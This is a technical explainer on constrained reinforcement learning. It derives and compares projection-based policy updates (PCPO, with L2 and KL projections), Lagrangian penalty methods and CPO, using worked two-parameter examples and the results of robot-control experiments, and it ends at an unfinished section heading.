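# Projecting policy updates onto a safety constraint, compared with Lagrangian penalties

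## Learning a policy under a cost limit

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as the controller of a robot, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to earn more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, and limits how much of it the agent may accumulate on average. The limit usually represents a safety requirement. Two common ways to enforce it are to project each updated policy back onto the set of permitted policies, and to subtract the cost from the reward after multiplying it by a weight that changes during training.

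Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, set up a task that shows the conflict plainly. In their Circle task a simulated robot (a point mass, a four-legged "ant" or a simple humanoid) earns reward for running around a wide circle, but must stay inside a strip much narrower than the circle. If the robot is at position $(x, y)$, at distance $r$ from the centre, with velocity $(v_x, v_y)$, and the circle has radius $d$, the reward at each step is

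$$R = \frac{x v_y - y v_x}{1 + |r - d|}$$

and the cost is 1 whenever $|x|$ exceeds the half-width of the strip, and 0 otherwise. For the point mass the radius is 15 and the half-width 2.5. At the point (15, 0), moving along the circle at unit speed, it earns 15 and pays a cost of 1. At (2.5, 0), on the edge of the strip, the same speed upwards earns about 0.19 and costs nothing. No physical wall stands at the edge, so the agent meets the boundary only as a cost. The agents that Achiam and colleagues trained on reward alone broke the limit.

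### Policies, returns and the feasible set

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns to each state $s$ a probability $\pi(a|s)$ for every action $a$. In the work that follows it is nearly always a neural network with parameters $\theta$. The return is the total reward over a run, with later steps counting for less: a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. Achiam and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.995$, so a reward 500 steps into a run (the length of an ant's episode) has about 8% of the weight of one at the start. Cost adds up in the same way, which gives every policy two expected totals:

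$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_t\Big].$$

The task is then to maximise $J_R(\pi)$ subject to

$$J_C(\pi) \le h,$$

where $h$ is the cost limit. In the Circle experiments $h$ was 5 for the point mass and 10 for the ant and the humanoid. The policies that satisfy the inequality make up the feasible set. If there are several kinds of cost, each has its own limit and a feasible policy respects them all.

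A decision problem of this form is called a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which its publisher describes as covering a single controller with several objectives, such as low delay and high throughput. Altman showed that a CMDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that does not change over time, though it may have to randomise. One constraint can be enough to require this, although *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) mentions randomising in connection with several. Suppose the agent makes a single choice between a safe action, with reward 0 and cost 0, and a risky one, with reward 1 and cost 1, under a limit of 0.5 on expected cost. The best feasible policy takes the risky action half the time, and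 no feasible deterministic policy does as well.

When the problem is small and its dynamics are known, linear programming finds the optimum. The unknowns are the discounted frequencies with which the agent visits each state and takes each action there, and expected reward and expected cost are both linear in those frequencies. This method is far from practical for a walking robot with continuous joint angles, which is why researchers are interested in algorithms that improve a neural network step by step.

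The inequality limits only the average cost over episodes. A policy that incurs no cost in half its episodes and $2h$, twice the limit, in the other half is therefore feasible. Some costs can tolerate this, but Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of motor torque, where a single excess can ruin the hardware, so the limit has to hold at every step. Methods for such per-step limits often correct individual actions before the robot executes them. The projection and penalty methods compared below instead adjust the whole policy to limit its expected cost.

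### Why a fixed penalty is hard to set

A designer could drop the constraint and subtract the cost from the reward, training the agent on $R - \lambda C$ for some fixed weight $\lambda$. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued that reward and cost should stay separate. Their main reason is that there is no invertible map from a desired level of safety to the right weight, or at least none that a designer could check before training. The weight sets the trade-off between reward and cost, but the amount of cost the agent incurs under that trade-off depends on the task, the robot and what the agent has learned.

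In the Ant-Circle task, Achiam and colleagues tried fixed penalty weights of 1, 5 and 50. With a weight of 1, the ant pursued reward but incurred very high cost. With a weight of 5, it avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward. A usable weight may lie between 1 and 5, but the requirement that expected cost be at most 10 doesn't indicate what it is.

The choice between a safe and a risky action shows why the outcome can jump like this. A policy that takes the risky action with probability $p$ has a penalised reward of $p(1 - \lambda)$. For any weight below 1 the best $p$ is 1, which breaks the limit, and for any weight above 1 it is 0, which earns nothing. At exactly 1 all values of $p$ tie, so maximising the penalised reward does not single out the right one. In an example from *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), the task is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between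 0 and $\pi/2$, while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some level $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The answer is $x = \arcsin \epsilon$. But the weighted sum $\cos x + \lambda \sin x$ is concave, so its minimum is always at an end of the interval, and no weight makes the right answer even tie for the minimum. Neural-network policies have no guarantee against this, because their reward and cost are non-convex in the parameters.

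Even where a good weight exists, finding it takes repeated training runs. Ramirez and colleagues describe using seven complete runs to search for a weight that would leave a network with half its parameters. *Position* is about deep learning in general, but reinforcement learning involves similar searches. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a sweep of eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1000, where the chosen weight had to give the lowest violation rate without a clear loss of return. That was 0.3 in one navigation task and 1 in another, but no tested weight met the criterion in a third task, CarGoal.

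Ray and colleagues add two reasons of a different kind for using a cost limit. First, safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost further doesn't make the system meaningfully safer. A limit can express this, unlike a penalty weight. Second, a cost function for "do not strike a human" stays relevant whatever the robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product is of little help with the next. Ramirez and colleagues add accountability as a reason. Raising a limit from 10 to 20 visibly relaxes the requirement, whereas lowering a penalty weight also relaxes it but looks like routine tuning.

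Critics object that a designer can misspecify a separate cost function as easily as a reward function. Ray and colleagues answer that people can teach an agent costs with the same techniques they use to teach it rewards, and they conjecture that separating the two makes the teaching easier. This hope is reasonable, but it doesn't rebut the objection. Neither projection nor an adaptive penalty helps if the cost function assigns no cost to the harm.

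### Predicting the cost of a policy before it runs

After each batch of experience, the algorithm must pick parameters for a new policy that meets the cost limit, before that policy has run. This is difficult because the new policy's cost depends on the states it will reach, whereas the data come from states that the current policy $\pi_k$ reached. An ant that has only shuffled around near the centre has seen little of what lies beyond the strip, and an update that teaches it to run may take it there in every episode. Running each candidate policy to measure its cost would be slow, and on a real robot it would cause the harm that the limit is meant to prevent.

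The way round this starts from the advantage. The reward advantage $A_R^\pi(s,a)$ is the extra return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on, compared with following $\pi$ all along. The cost advantage $A_C^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity for cost. An exact identity relates it to the cost of a new policy $\pi'$:

$$J_C(\pi') = J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{with } a \sim \pi' \text{ and } s \sim d^{\pi'}.$$

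Here $d^{\pi'}$ is the discounted distribution of states that $\pi'$ visits, the only term that is unknown before running $\pi'$. The surrogate cost replaces it with $d^{\pi_k}$, so the states can come from data collected with $\pi_k$. Weighting each recorded action by $\pi'(a|s)/\pi_k(a|s)$ corrects for the change in action probabilities. The surrogate reward uses the same replacement and weighting.

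For a very small change of policy the surrogate is right to first order. For a larger one it can be badly wrong, because the new policy wanders into states that the data hardly cover. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on the error that grows with the average divergence between the old and new action distributions. So the algorithm keeps the new policy close, inside a trust region:

$$\overline{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi', \pi_k) \le \delta.$$

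The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here $\overline{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the divergence between the new and the old action probabilities, averaged over the states that the current policy visits, and $\delta$ is the size of the region. Achiam and colleagues used 0.01 throughout. If a policy draws its action from a bell curve and its only parameter is the curve's mean, a $\delta$ of 0.01 lets the mean move by up to about 0.14 standard deviations in one update.

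A network with thousands of parameters needs one more simplification. Near $\theta_k$, the current parameters, the surrogates are almost linear in $\theta$ and the KL divergence is almost quadratic, so the choice of an update becomes

$$\max_\theta \; g^T(\theta - \theta_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a^T(\theta - \theta_k) + b \le 0, \quad \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_k)^T H (\theta - \theta_k) \le \delta.$$

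| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $g$ | Reward gradient | Direction in parameter space that raises surrogate reward fastest |
| $a$ | Cost gradient | Direction that raises surrogate cost fastest |
| $H$ | Fisher matrix | How far a small parameter change moves the action probabilities |
| $b$ | Excess cost | $J_C(\pi_k) - h$: positive over the limit, negative when there is slack |
| $\delta$ | Trust-region size | Largest average KL divergence allowed in one update |

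The Fisher matrix $H$ measures the size of an update by how much it changes the policy. Changing one parameter may transform the robot's gait, while the same change to another has no visible effect, so the first is a long step under $H$ and the second is a short one. The excess cost $b$ determines how much the update must lower the surrogate cost or may raise it. If the ant's expected cost is 13 and the limit is 10, then $b = 3$ and the update must lower the surrogate cost by at least 3. If the expected cost is 6, then $b = -4$ and the update may raise the surrogate cost by up to 4.

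These letters come from *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020). Achiam and colleagues write $b$ for the cost gradient and $c$ for the excess, so it is easy to confuse the symbols when reading the two papers side by side. Yang and colleagues also leave the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ out of their linearised constraint, although their version of the identity includes it. The factor is 200 when $\gamma = 0.995$, and $a$ has to include it for $a^T(\theta - \theta_k)$ to be in the same units as $b$.

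### Two answers, and two meanings of safe

The projection method proposed by Yang and colleagues first takes the best reward step inside the trust region, ignoring the cost limit. If the resulting policy violates the linearised constraint, the method replaces it with the nearest policy that satisfies the constraint. *CSPO* (2026) points out that the method therefore accounts for feasibility only after the reward step.

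Lagrangian relaxation keeps the penalised reward $R - \lambda C$ but adjusts $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, during training instead of fixing it in advance. The multiplier rises while cost is over the limit and falls while it is under.

Which of these is preferable depends partly on when the policy has to be safe. If all training takes place in a simulator, a simulated ant can leave the strip without harming anyone, and only the final policy matters. A robot that learns on a factory floor has to respect the limit while it is still learning. The kind of penalty training that Achiam and colleagues used for comparison guarantees that the policy meets the limit only at convergence. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced violations during training to a multiplier that oscillates and overshoots. Zhang, Zhang and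 colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, still report the same problem, including in the method that Stooke and colleagues proposed to fix it. Projection applies a linearised surrogate of the limit at every update, so its intermediate policies can break the true limit too.

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) points out that the usual theoretical bounds for methods that adapt a multiplier sum violations across episodes, so episodes below the limit cancel out episodes above it. If the limit is 10 and a learner's expected cost alternates between 15 and 5, the violations sum to zero, even though every second episode is unsafe. Müller and colleagues count only the positive violations, which add up to 5 for every pair of episodes. They prove that a modified algorithm keeps this stricter total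 growing more slowly than the number of episodes. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions, so it does not carry over to neural networks.

In their experiments, Ray and colleagues measure the expected cost of the final policy and the cost rate, which is the total cost of a training run divided by its number of steps. The cost rate includes every accident during training, but because it is an average, a run with violent swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one, as they acknowledge. A learner whose cost alternates between 15 and 5 would have the same cost rate as one whose cost stays at 10.

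## Computing a projected policy update

Yang and colleagues call their method, a reward step followed by a projection, Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO). They modelled it on projected gradient descent, a general method for optimising under constraints. *Jointly Learning Environments and Control Policies with Projected Stochastic Gradient Ascent* (2020) describes the ascent version, which takes an ordinary gradient step and then moves to the closest allowed point. This projection is easy to compute when the allowed set is simple. If each parameter has to stay between two values, projecting means clipping any parameter that falls outside them. The set of policies that respect a cost limit has no such simple shape, but its linearised version does. The inequality $a^T(\theta - \theta_k) + b \le 0$ describes everything on one side of a flat boundary, and a short formula gives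 the nearest point on that side.

### One update from start to finish

Starting from the current policy $\pi_k$, PCPO works through these steps:

1. Run $\pi_k$ and record the states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Average the discounted cost of the recorded episodes and subtract the limit $h$. The result is the excess cost $b$.
3. Estimate the reward advantage and the cost advantage of each recorded action. Differentiate the two surrogates to get the gradients $g$ and $a$, and set up a routine that multiplies any vector by the Fisher matrix $H$.
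4. Take the best reward step inside the trust region, which leads to an intermediate policy with parameters $\theta_{k+1/2}$.
5. Test whether $a^T(\theta_{k+1/2} - \theta_k) + b \le 0$.
6. If the test succeeds, keep the intermediate policy. If it fails, project.
7. Throw the data away, because they describe a policy that is no longer current, and start again.

Yang and colleagues used a lot of data for each update, collecting 50,000 time steps for the point mass and 100,000 for the ant. They set the trust-region size $\delta$ to $10^{-4}$, a hundredth of the value Achiam and colleagues used in their experiments, which makes each reward step a tenth as long. Small steps keep the linearised constraint close to the real one, which may be curved or even non-convex.

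### Deriving the formula

Write $x = \theta - \theta_k$ for the change in the parameters. The reward step solves

$$\max_x \; g^T x \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac{1}{2} x^T H x \le \delta.$$

The objective is linear, so the best $x$ lies on the edge of the trust region. At that point the gradient of the objective is parallel to the gradient of the constraint, which means that $g = \mu H x$ for some positive number $\mu$, and therefore $x = H^{-1}g/\mu$. Substituting this into $\tfrac{1}{2}x^T H x = \delta$ fixes $\mu$ and gives the reward step

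$$x_r = \eta\, H^{-1} g, \qquad \eta = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^T H^{-1} g}}.$$

The direction $H^{-1}g$ is called the natural gradient. It moves less than $g$ along the directions that change the policy's behaviour most. The factor $\eta$ scales it to reach the edge of the trust region. This step is the whole update in trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a standard algorithm that ignores costs.

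The projection step looks for the closest point to $x_r$ that satisfies the linearised limit:

$$\min_x \; \tfrac{1}{2}(x - x_r)^T L\, (x - x_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a^T x + b \le 0.$$

The matrix $L$ determines what "closest" means. With $L = I$, the identity matrix, the distance is the ordinary one between parameter vectors, and the projection is called the L2 projection. With $L = H$, the distance approximates the KL divergence between the two policies' action distributions, and the projection is called the KL projection.

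If $x_r$ already satisfies the limit, it is its own nearest point. Otherwise the nearest point lies on the boundary, and the same argument about parallel gradients gives $x = x_r - \nu L^{-1} a$ for some positive $\nu$. Requiring $a^T x + b = 0$ then fixes $\nu$. Putting the cases together, Yang and colleagues arrive at

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \eta H^{-1} g - \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\eta\, a^T H^{-1} g + b}{a^T L^{-1} a}\right) L^{-1} a.$$

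The numerator is the excess cost that the surrogate predicts after the reward step, which is the existing excess plus the change the step causes. The denominator is how much the surrogate cost falls per unit of movement along $-L^{-1}a$, so the ratio $\nu$ is the distance to move in that direction.

The $\max(0, \cdot)$ turns the projection off when the predicted excess is negative. Without it, the formula would push every policy with slack up to the limit, whether or not that increased reward. The predicted excess depends on the reward step as well as on $b$, so a policy well within its limit can still need a projection if the step would carry it over. A policy slightly over the limit needs none if the step would lower its cost enough.

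With the KL projection, the formula also has a close connection to the penalty method. When $L = H$ and the projection is on, the update becomes

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \eta H^{-1}\Big(g - \frac{\nu}{\eta}\, a\Big).$$

This is the direction a natural-gradient method would take on the penalised reward $R - \lambda C$ with $\lambda = \nu/\eta$. A KL projection is therefore equivalent to a penalty whose weight the algorithm recomputes at each update from the latest estimates of $g$, $a$ and $b$. A Lagrangian method instead adjusts its weight gradually from one update to the next. The L2 projection does not in general correspond to any penalty weight, because $H^{-1}$ multiplies the reward gradient but not the cost gradient.

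PCPO always removes all of the predicted excess. *CSPO* starts from the same geometry, using the shortest L2 step from the current policy to the linearised limit, but its corrections aim to remove only a fraction of the violation. *CSPO* argues that aiming exactly at the boundary can be too aggressive because the gradient estimates are noisy.

### An example with two parameters

Suppose that a policy has two parameters and that

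$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad g = (4, 1), \quad a = (2, 1), \quad b = -0.1, \quad \delta = 0.025.$$

The policy has a slack of 0.1. Changing the first parameter alters its behaviour more than changing the second by the same amount.

For the reward step, $H^{-1}g = (1, 1)$ and $g^T H^{-1} g = 5$, so $\eta = \sqrt{0.05/5} = 0.1$ and the step is $(0.1, 0.1)$. It raises the surrogate reward by $4 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.1 = 0.5$ and the surrogate cost by $2 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.1 = 0.3$. The cost increase exceeds the slack by 0.2, so the test fails and PCPO has to project.

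The L2 projection moves the update back along $a$. Since $a^T a = 5$, $\nu = 0.2/5 = 0.04$, the correction is $0.04 \times (2, 1) = (0.08, 0.04)$, and the final update is $(0.02, 0.06)$. The KL projection moves the update back along $H^{-1}a = (0.5, 1)$. Since $a^T H^{-1} a = 2$, $\nu = 0.2/2 = 0.1$, the correction is $0.1 \times (0.5, 1) = (0.05, 0.1)$, and the final update is $(0.05, 0)$.

| | Change in parameters | Gain in surrogate reward | Excess cost |
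|---|---|---|---|
| Reward step only | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| After L2 projection | (0.02, 0.06) | 0.14 | 0 |
| After KL projection | (0.05, 0) | 0.20 | 0 |

Both projections land exactly on the limit, but the KL projection keeps more of the reward. It cuts more from the second parameter, which contributes little reward, and less from the first, which contributes a lot. The penalty weight above is $\nu/\eta = 1$, and $g - a = (2, 0)$ points along the first parameter only. Neither result is the best update that the linearised problem permits, because PCPO fixes the reward step before accounting for the cost, whereas CPO (Achiam et al.) solves for both together.

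If $b$ were $-0.4$ instead, the predicted excess would be $0.3 - 0.4 = -0.1$, so the $\max$ would return 0 and PCPO would keep the full reward step.

If an implementer leaves the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ out of the cost gradient in this example, where $\gamma = 0.995$, the computed $a$ is $(0.01, 0.005)$, which is 200 times too small. The algorithm then predicts that the reward step adds 0.0015 to the cost, well within the remaining slack, and skips the projection. When the current policy is over the limit, the same mistake makes the correction for $b$ 200 times too long.

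### Avoiding the inverse of the Fisher matrix

The formula contains $H^{-1}$, which is impractical to compute for a real network. The ant's policy has 32 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and 8 action dimensions. That makes roughly 4,500 parameters, so $H$ has about 20 million entries. For larger networks, $H$ quickly becomes too big even to store.

PCPO needs only the vectors $H^{-1}g$ and $H^{-1}a$, and it can compute them without forming $H$. For example, $H^{-1}a$ is the solution $d$ of $Hd = a$. The conjugate gradient method solves such equations by multiplying $H$ by one vector per iteration and using each product to improve its estimate of the solution. A program can compute each product from the average KL divergence by differentiating the divergence, taking the dot product of the gradient with the vector, and differentiating again.

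In the two-parameter example, the method starts from zero, and its first iteration moves along $a$ to $(0.59, 0.29)$. The second reaches the exact answer, $(0.5, 1)$. In exact arithmetic the method never needs more iterations than there are parameters, but thousands of iterations per update would be too slow, so Yang and colleagues stopped after 10. Stopping early changes the projection. For example, the first iteration gives a multiple of $a$, so stopping there would produce the L2 correction instead of the intended KL one.

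The number of iterations needed for a good answer grows with the condition number of $H$, its largest singular value divided by its smallest. These two values, which for $H$ are also its largest and smallest eigenvalues, measure how strongly the policy responds to a parameter change in its most and least sensitive directions. In the example they are 4 and 1. Slow convergence caused trouble in Yang and colleagues' Grid task, where the agent controls the traffic lights of a road network and no light may stay red for more than seven seconds at a time. PCPO with the KL projection violated the constraint more than TRPO, which ignores it. Yang and colleagues found that $H$ was ill-conditioned (its condition number was large) and that ten iterations approximated $H^{-1}a$ poorly. With 20 iterations, the error shrank and the policy satisfied the constraint better.

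However, a correction along an inaccurate direction $d$ can still end exactly on the linearised constraint boundary. If $a^T d > 0$ and $x_r$ is the reward step the algorithm actually took, subtracting $\frac{a^T x_r + b}{a^T d}\,d$ from $x_r$ reaches the boundary. But a poor $d$ may make $a^T d$ small, and the correction can then be long enough to carry the policy to where the linearisation no longer holds. The numerator can also be wrong. The code in the documentation for OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, computes $g^T H^{-1} a$ from the approximate $H^{-1}a$, whereas the formula uses $a^T H^{-1} g$. The two are equal with an exact inverse but can differ when $H^{-1}a$ and $H^{-1}g$ come from separately truncated solutions. If they differ, using the first makes the update stop short of the boundary or overshoot it. Computing $a^T x_r$ from the actual step avoids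 this error without extra computation.

OmniSafe also has a damping setting, which adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to $H$. This prevents enormous steps in directions that barely change the policy. It also makes $H$ invertible, which the derivation assumes but which isn't guaranteed in practice. Heavy damping brings $H$ closer to a multiple of the identity, which moves the KL projection towards the L2 projection. Finally, OmniSafe passes the projected step to a search routine that decides whether to accept it, although Yang and colleagues present PCPO as a method that needs no such search.

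The L2 projection saves some of this work, since $L^{-1}a$ is simply $a$. It still has to solve for $H^{-1}g$ in the reward step.

### Several cost limits

For a policy with more than one cost, Yang and colleagues propose alternating projections, projecting the policy onto the first limit, then the result onto the second, and so on. A single pass may not be enough, because satisfying one limit can violate another.

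Suppose the example has a second cost with gradient $(2, -2)$ and a slack of 0.05. The reward step $(0.1, 0.1)$ leaves this cost unchanged, but the KL projection onto the first limit moves the update to $(0.05, 0)$, where the second cost exceeds its limit by 0.05. Projecting onto the second limit then moves the update to $(0.045, 0.02)$, where the first cost exceeds its limit by 0.01. After another round of both projections, the update is $(0.042, 0.017)$ and the first cost is 0.001 over its limit. Each further round cuts the excess by a factor of ten.

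The projections here converge quickly, but progress can be very slow when two limits pull in nearly opposite directions. If no update satisfies all the linearised limits, the projections never converge. When they do converge, they reach a point that satisfies every limit, but it isn't always the nearest such point.

An older algorithm treats the limits jointly. Uchibe and Doya, in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning from Intrinsic and Extrinsic Rewards*, a book chapter from 2009, combined policy gradients with a gradient projection method that J. B. Rosen published in 1960. They had introduced the approach in a paper in 2007. Their algorithm first identifies the active constraints, those that the current policy has reached or broken. It then collects the gradients of these constraints in a matrix $N$ and multiplies the reward gradient by

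$$P = I - N(N^T N)^{-1} N^T,$$

which removes every component that would change an active constraint, to first order. What remains is a direction that slides along all the active boundaries at once. A separate restoration move brings the policy back from constraints that it has broken. If the projected gradient is zero, the algorithm checks the multipliers to see whether one of the constraints is holding the policy back unnecessarily, and drops it from the active set.

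In a test problem with three states and three constraints, Uchibe and Doya's algorithm found the optimal policy that satisfied all the constraints. A learner that maximised the sum of all the rewards earned more of the main reward but violated a constraint.

Unlike PCPO, Uchibe and Doya's method projects the direction of the update, and only once a constraint is active. In the two-parameter example the policy still has slack, so their rule would let it follow the reward gradient freely, and a long enough step would take it over the limit. Achiam and colleagues criticized the 2007 method because it can't prevent a policy from becoming unsafe in the first place. PCPO projects the policy that the reward step produces, so a constraint takes effect as soon as the surrogate predicts that the step will break it.

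### L2 or KL: what the theory supports

The KL and L2 projections can lead training to different final policies. PCPO stops changing a policy on the constraint boundary when the correction cancels the reward step. With the KL projection, this happens when $g$ is a positive multiple of $a$. Any change that raises reward to first order then raises cost too, which is the usual condition for a constrained optimum. With the L2 projection, it happens when $H^{-1}g$ is a positive multiple of $a$, which can occur at a policy whose reward could still be increased without violating the constraint.

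With $H$ and $g$ from the example, but $a = (1, 1)$ and $b = 0$, the reward step is $(0.1, 0.1)$. The L2 correction is equal to this step and cancels it, leaving the policy unchanged. The KL projection instead gives the update $(0.06, -0.06)$, which increases reward by 0.18 without changing the cost.

This happens because the reward step measures distance with $H$, while the L2 projection measures it with $I$. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2014) argues that the projection after a natural-gradient step should use a distance compatible with that step. In a simple example from the paper, a compatible projection led to the optimal solution and an incompatible one led to the worst. An incompatible projection also produced inferior policies in a more realistic control problem with six-dimensional states and actions.

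Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025) show in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* that L2 projection is compatible with an ordinary gradient step when the method uses Euclidean distance throughout. Their algorithm starts with a controller known to be safe. It runs a few recent parameter changes to evaluate their safety, builds a conservative estimate of the safe region from the results, and projects each plain gradient step onto that region. They prove that the projected update is never longer than the original step and, unless it is zero, still improves the objective to first order. Because the algorithm searches only among combinations of recent updates, the size of the projection problem doesn't depend on the number of network parameters. However, it gives up the natural gradient, so its step size no longer reflects how much the policy's behaviour changes.

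Yang and colleagues tried to state when each version of PCPO improves reward, in terms of the singular values of $H$. They assume that the reward is smooth, in the sense that its gradient changes by at most $\ell$ times the distance moved. For the KL projection their condition is

$$\sigma_{\min}(H) > \frac{\ell \eta}{2},$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(H)$ is the smallest singular value. In the two-parameter example, with $\sigma_{\min}(H) = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, it holds if $\ell$ is below 20. The smallest singular value matters because the trust region is widest in the direction to which the policy is least sensitive. The parameters can travel far in that direction, and over a long distance the curvature of the reward can wipe out the predicted gain. The proof assumes that the current policy is feasible. It also gives a sufficient condition only, so an update that fails it may still raise reward.

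Yang and colleagues' theorem for the L2 projection requires that the largest singular value of $H$ be at most 1 and that $\eta < 2/\ell$, but it does not hold as stated. In the earlier example with $a = (3, 1)$ and $b = 0$, the L2 projection turns the reward step into $(-0.02, 0.06)$, which lowers the surrogate reward by 0.02. Dividing $H$ by 4 reduces its largest singular value to 1, which meets the first condition, but it also doubles the update, so the surrogate reward falls by 0.04. If the reward is exactly linear, $\ell$ can be arbitrarily small, so the second condition also holds and the theorem wrongly implies an improvement. The error in the proof is the removal of $H^{-1}$ from an inequality, which isn't valid in general. With the same $a$ and $b$ and the original $H$, the KL projection produces a small gain of about 0.008.

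Yang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the condition number of $H$ for the L2 projection, but the derivation contains a separate mistake. It treats the largest singular value of $H^{-1}$ as the smallest singular value of $H$, when it is the reciprocal. With the correct value, the bound no longer follows. They suggest monitoring the singular values during training to decide which projection to use. This is still a sensible way to judge whether the KL projection can be trusted, but their inequalities don't establish when the L2 projection is safe to choose.

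The KL stopping rule is a first-order condition, so it can hold at a point that is not a maximum. Yang and colleagues compare the KL and L2 versions on a small problem, maximising $5x_1^2 - x_2^2$ subject to $x_1 + x_2 \le -1$, which has no finite optimum. From the starting point $(0.5, -2)$, the L2 version correctly diverges, while the KL version settles at what they call a local optimum. On the boundary, the KL condition holds exactly at $(0.25, -1.25)$, but the objective is lower there than anywhere else on the boundary. Yang and colleagues caution that the example doesn't show L2 to be better in general.

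### L2 or KL: what the experiments found

Yang and colleagues compared the two projections on six tasks. Four were the Circle task and a Gather task, each run with a point mass and an ant. In Gather, the robot collects green apples but may pick up only a limited number of red fruit. The other two tasks were Grid and Bottleneck, in which the agent steers autonomous vehicles through a merge without holding up human drivers for too long.

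Overall, the L2 projection satisfied the constraints better, and the KL projection improved reward more steadily. Reward fluctuated under L2 in both Circle tasks and in the ant Gather task. This fits the theory, since the L2 correction ignores $H$ and can undo much of the reward step.

The advantage of L2 on constraints is harder to explain. In theory, both projections end on the same linearised boundary, so any difference must come from errors in the estimates, the solution of the equations or the linearisation itself. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the Fisher matrix, which is difficult to estimate for a policy with many parameters and enters the KL correction but not the L2 one. The results across tasks support this explanation. L2 accumulated fewer violations than KL in the ant and traffic tasks, but not in the two point-mass tasks, where the robot has only 9 state variables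 and 2 action variables. The Grid experiment with 20 iterations also supports it, since a better approximation to $H^{-1}a$ reduced the KL projection's violations.

The ranking also changed under harder constraints, with the limit set to zero and a smaller safe area. The cost varied widely under the L2 projection in the point-mass Circle task, and L2 became stuck at a policy with poor reward in point-mass Gather. Only the KL projection both satisfied the constraint and achieved the highest reward in that comparison.

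Neither projection consistently achieved a higher final reward. L2 was ahead in Circle with the ant after about 2,250 updates, and behind in Gather with the point mass. With only five runs per task, these differences could be partly due to chance. The constraint results are more informative because they vary with the quality of $H$. The KL projection did well where the policy was small and the data plentiful, but lost its advantage where ten conjugate-gradient iterations could not compute its correction accurately.

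## Other ways to enforce the limit within one update

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues proposed three years before PCPO, avoids the loss of reward caused by projecting afterwards. Some other algorithms keep a separate projection but don't use the Fisher matrix, and others build the cost limit into the trust region.

### Solving for reward and cost together

At each update, CPO solves the whole linearised problem, maximising $g^T x$ subject to both $a^T x + b \le 0$ and $\tfrac{1}{2} x^T H x \le \delta$, where $x = \theta - \theta_k$ as before.

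A direct search over thousands of parameters would be slow, so CPO solves the dual problem, which has one unknown per constraint. Attach a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ to the cost limit and another, $\mu > 0$, to the trust region. For given multipliers the best step is

$$x = \frac{1}{\mu} H^{-1}(g - \lambda a),$$

and substituting it back leaves

$$\min_{\mu > 0,\, \lambda \ge 0} \; \frac{q - 2\lambda r + \lambda^2 s}{2\mu} + \mu\delta - \lambda b,$$

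where $q = g^T H^{-1} g$, $r = g^T H^{-1} a$ and $s = a^T H^{-1} a$. The original problem is convex, so the dual solution gives the best step whenever some step satisfies both constraints with room to spare. With $m$ cost limits the dual has $m + 1$ unknowns.

With a single limit no search is necessary. If the plain reward step already satisfies the linearised limit, $\lambda$ is 0 and CPO takes that step, exactly as PCPO would. Otherwise the best step lies where the boundary of the limit meets the edge of the trust region, and

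$$\mu = \sqrt{\frac{q - r^2/s}{2\delta - b^2/s}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{r + \mu b}{s}.$$

If the policy is over the limit and $b^2/s$ exceeds $2\delta$, no step inside the trust region can bring it back to the limit, so CPO takes a recovery step that only lowers the cost.

In the two-parameter example, $q = 5$, $r = 3$ and $s = 2$, so $\mu = 10/3$ and $\lambda = 4/3$. The step $(0.1, -0.1)$ uses exactly the slack of 0.1 and raises the surrogate reward by 0.30, compared with 0.20 for the KL projection.

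In the formulas from Achiam and colleagues, $\lambda$ is the trust-region multiplier, written $\mu$ here, and $\nu$ is the cost multiplier. Their printed dual and closed form fit the constraint $x^T H x \le \delta$, without the factor of one half, so an implementer needs to replace $\delta$ with $2\delta$. Without this correction, the example gives the step $(0.075, -0.05)$, which gains only 0.25 and uses half of the trust region.

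### What projecting afterwards gives up

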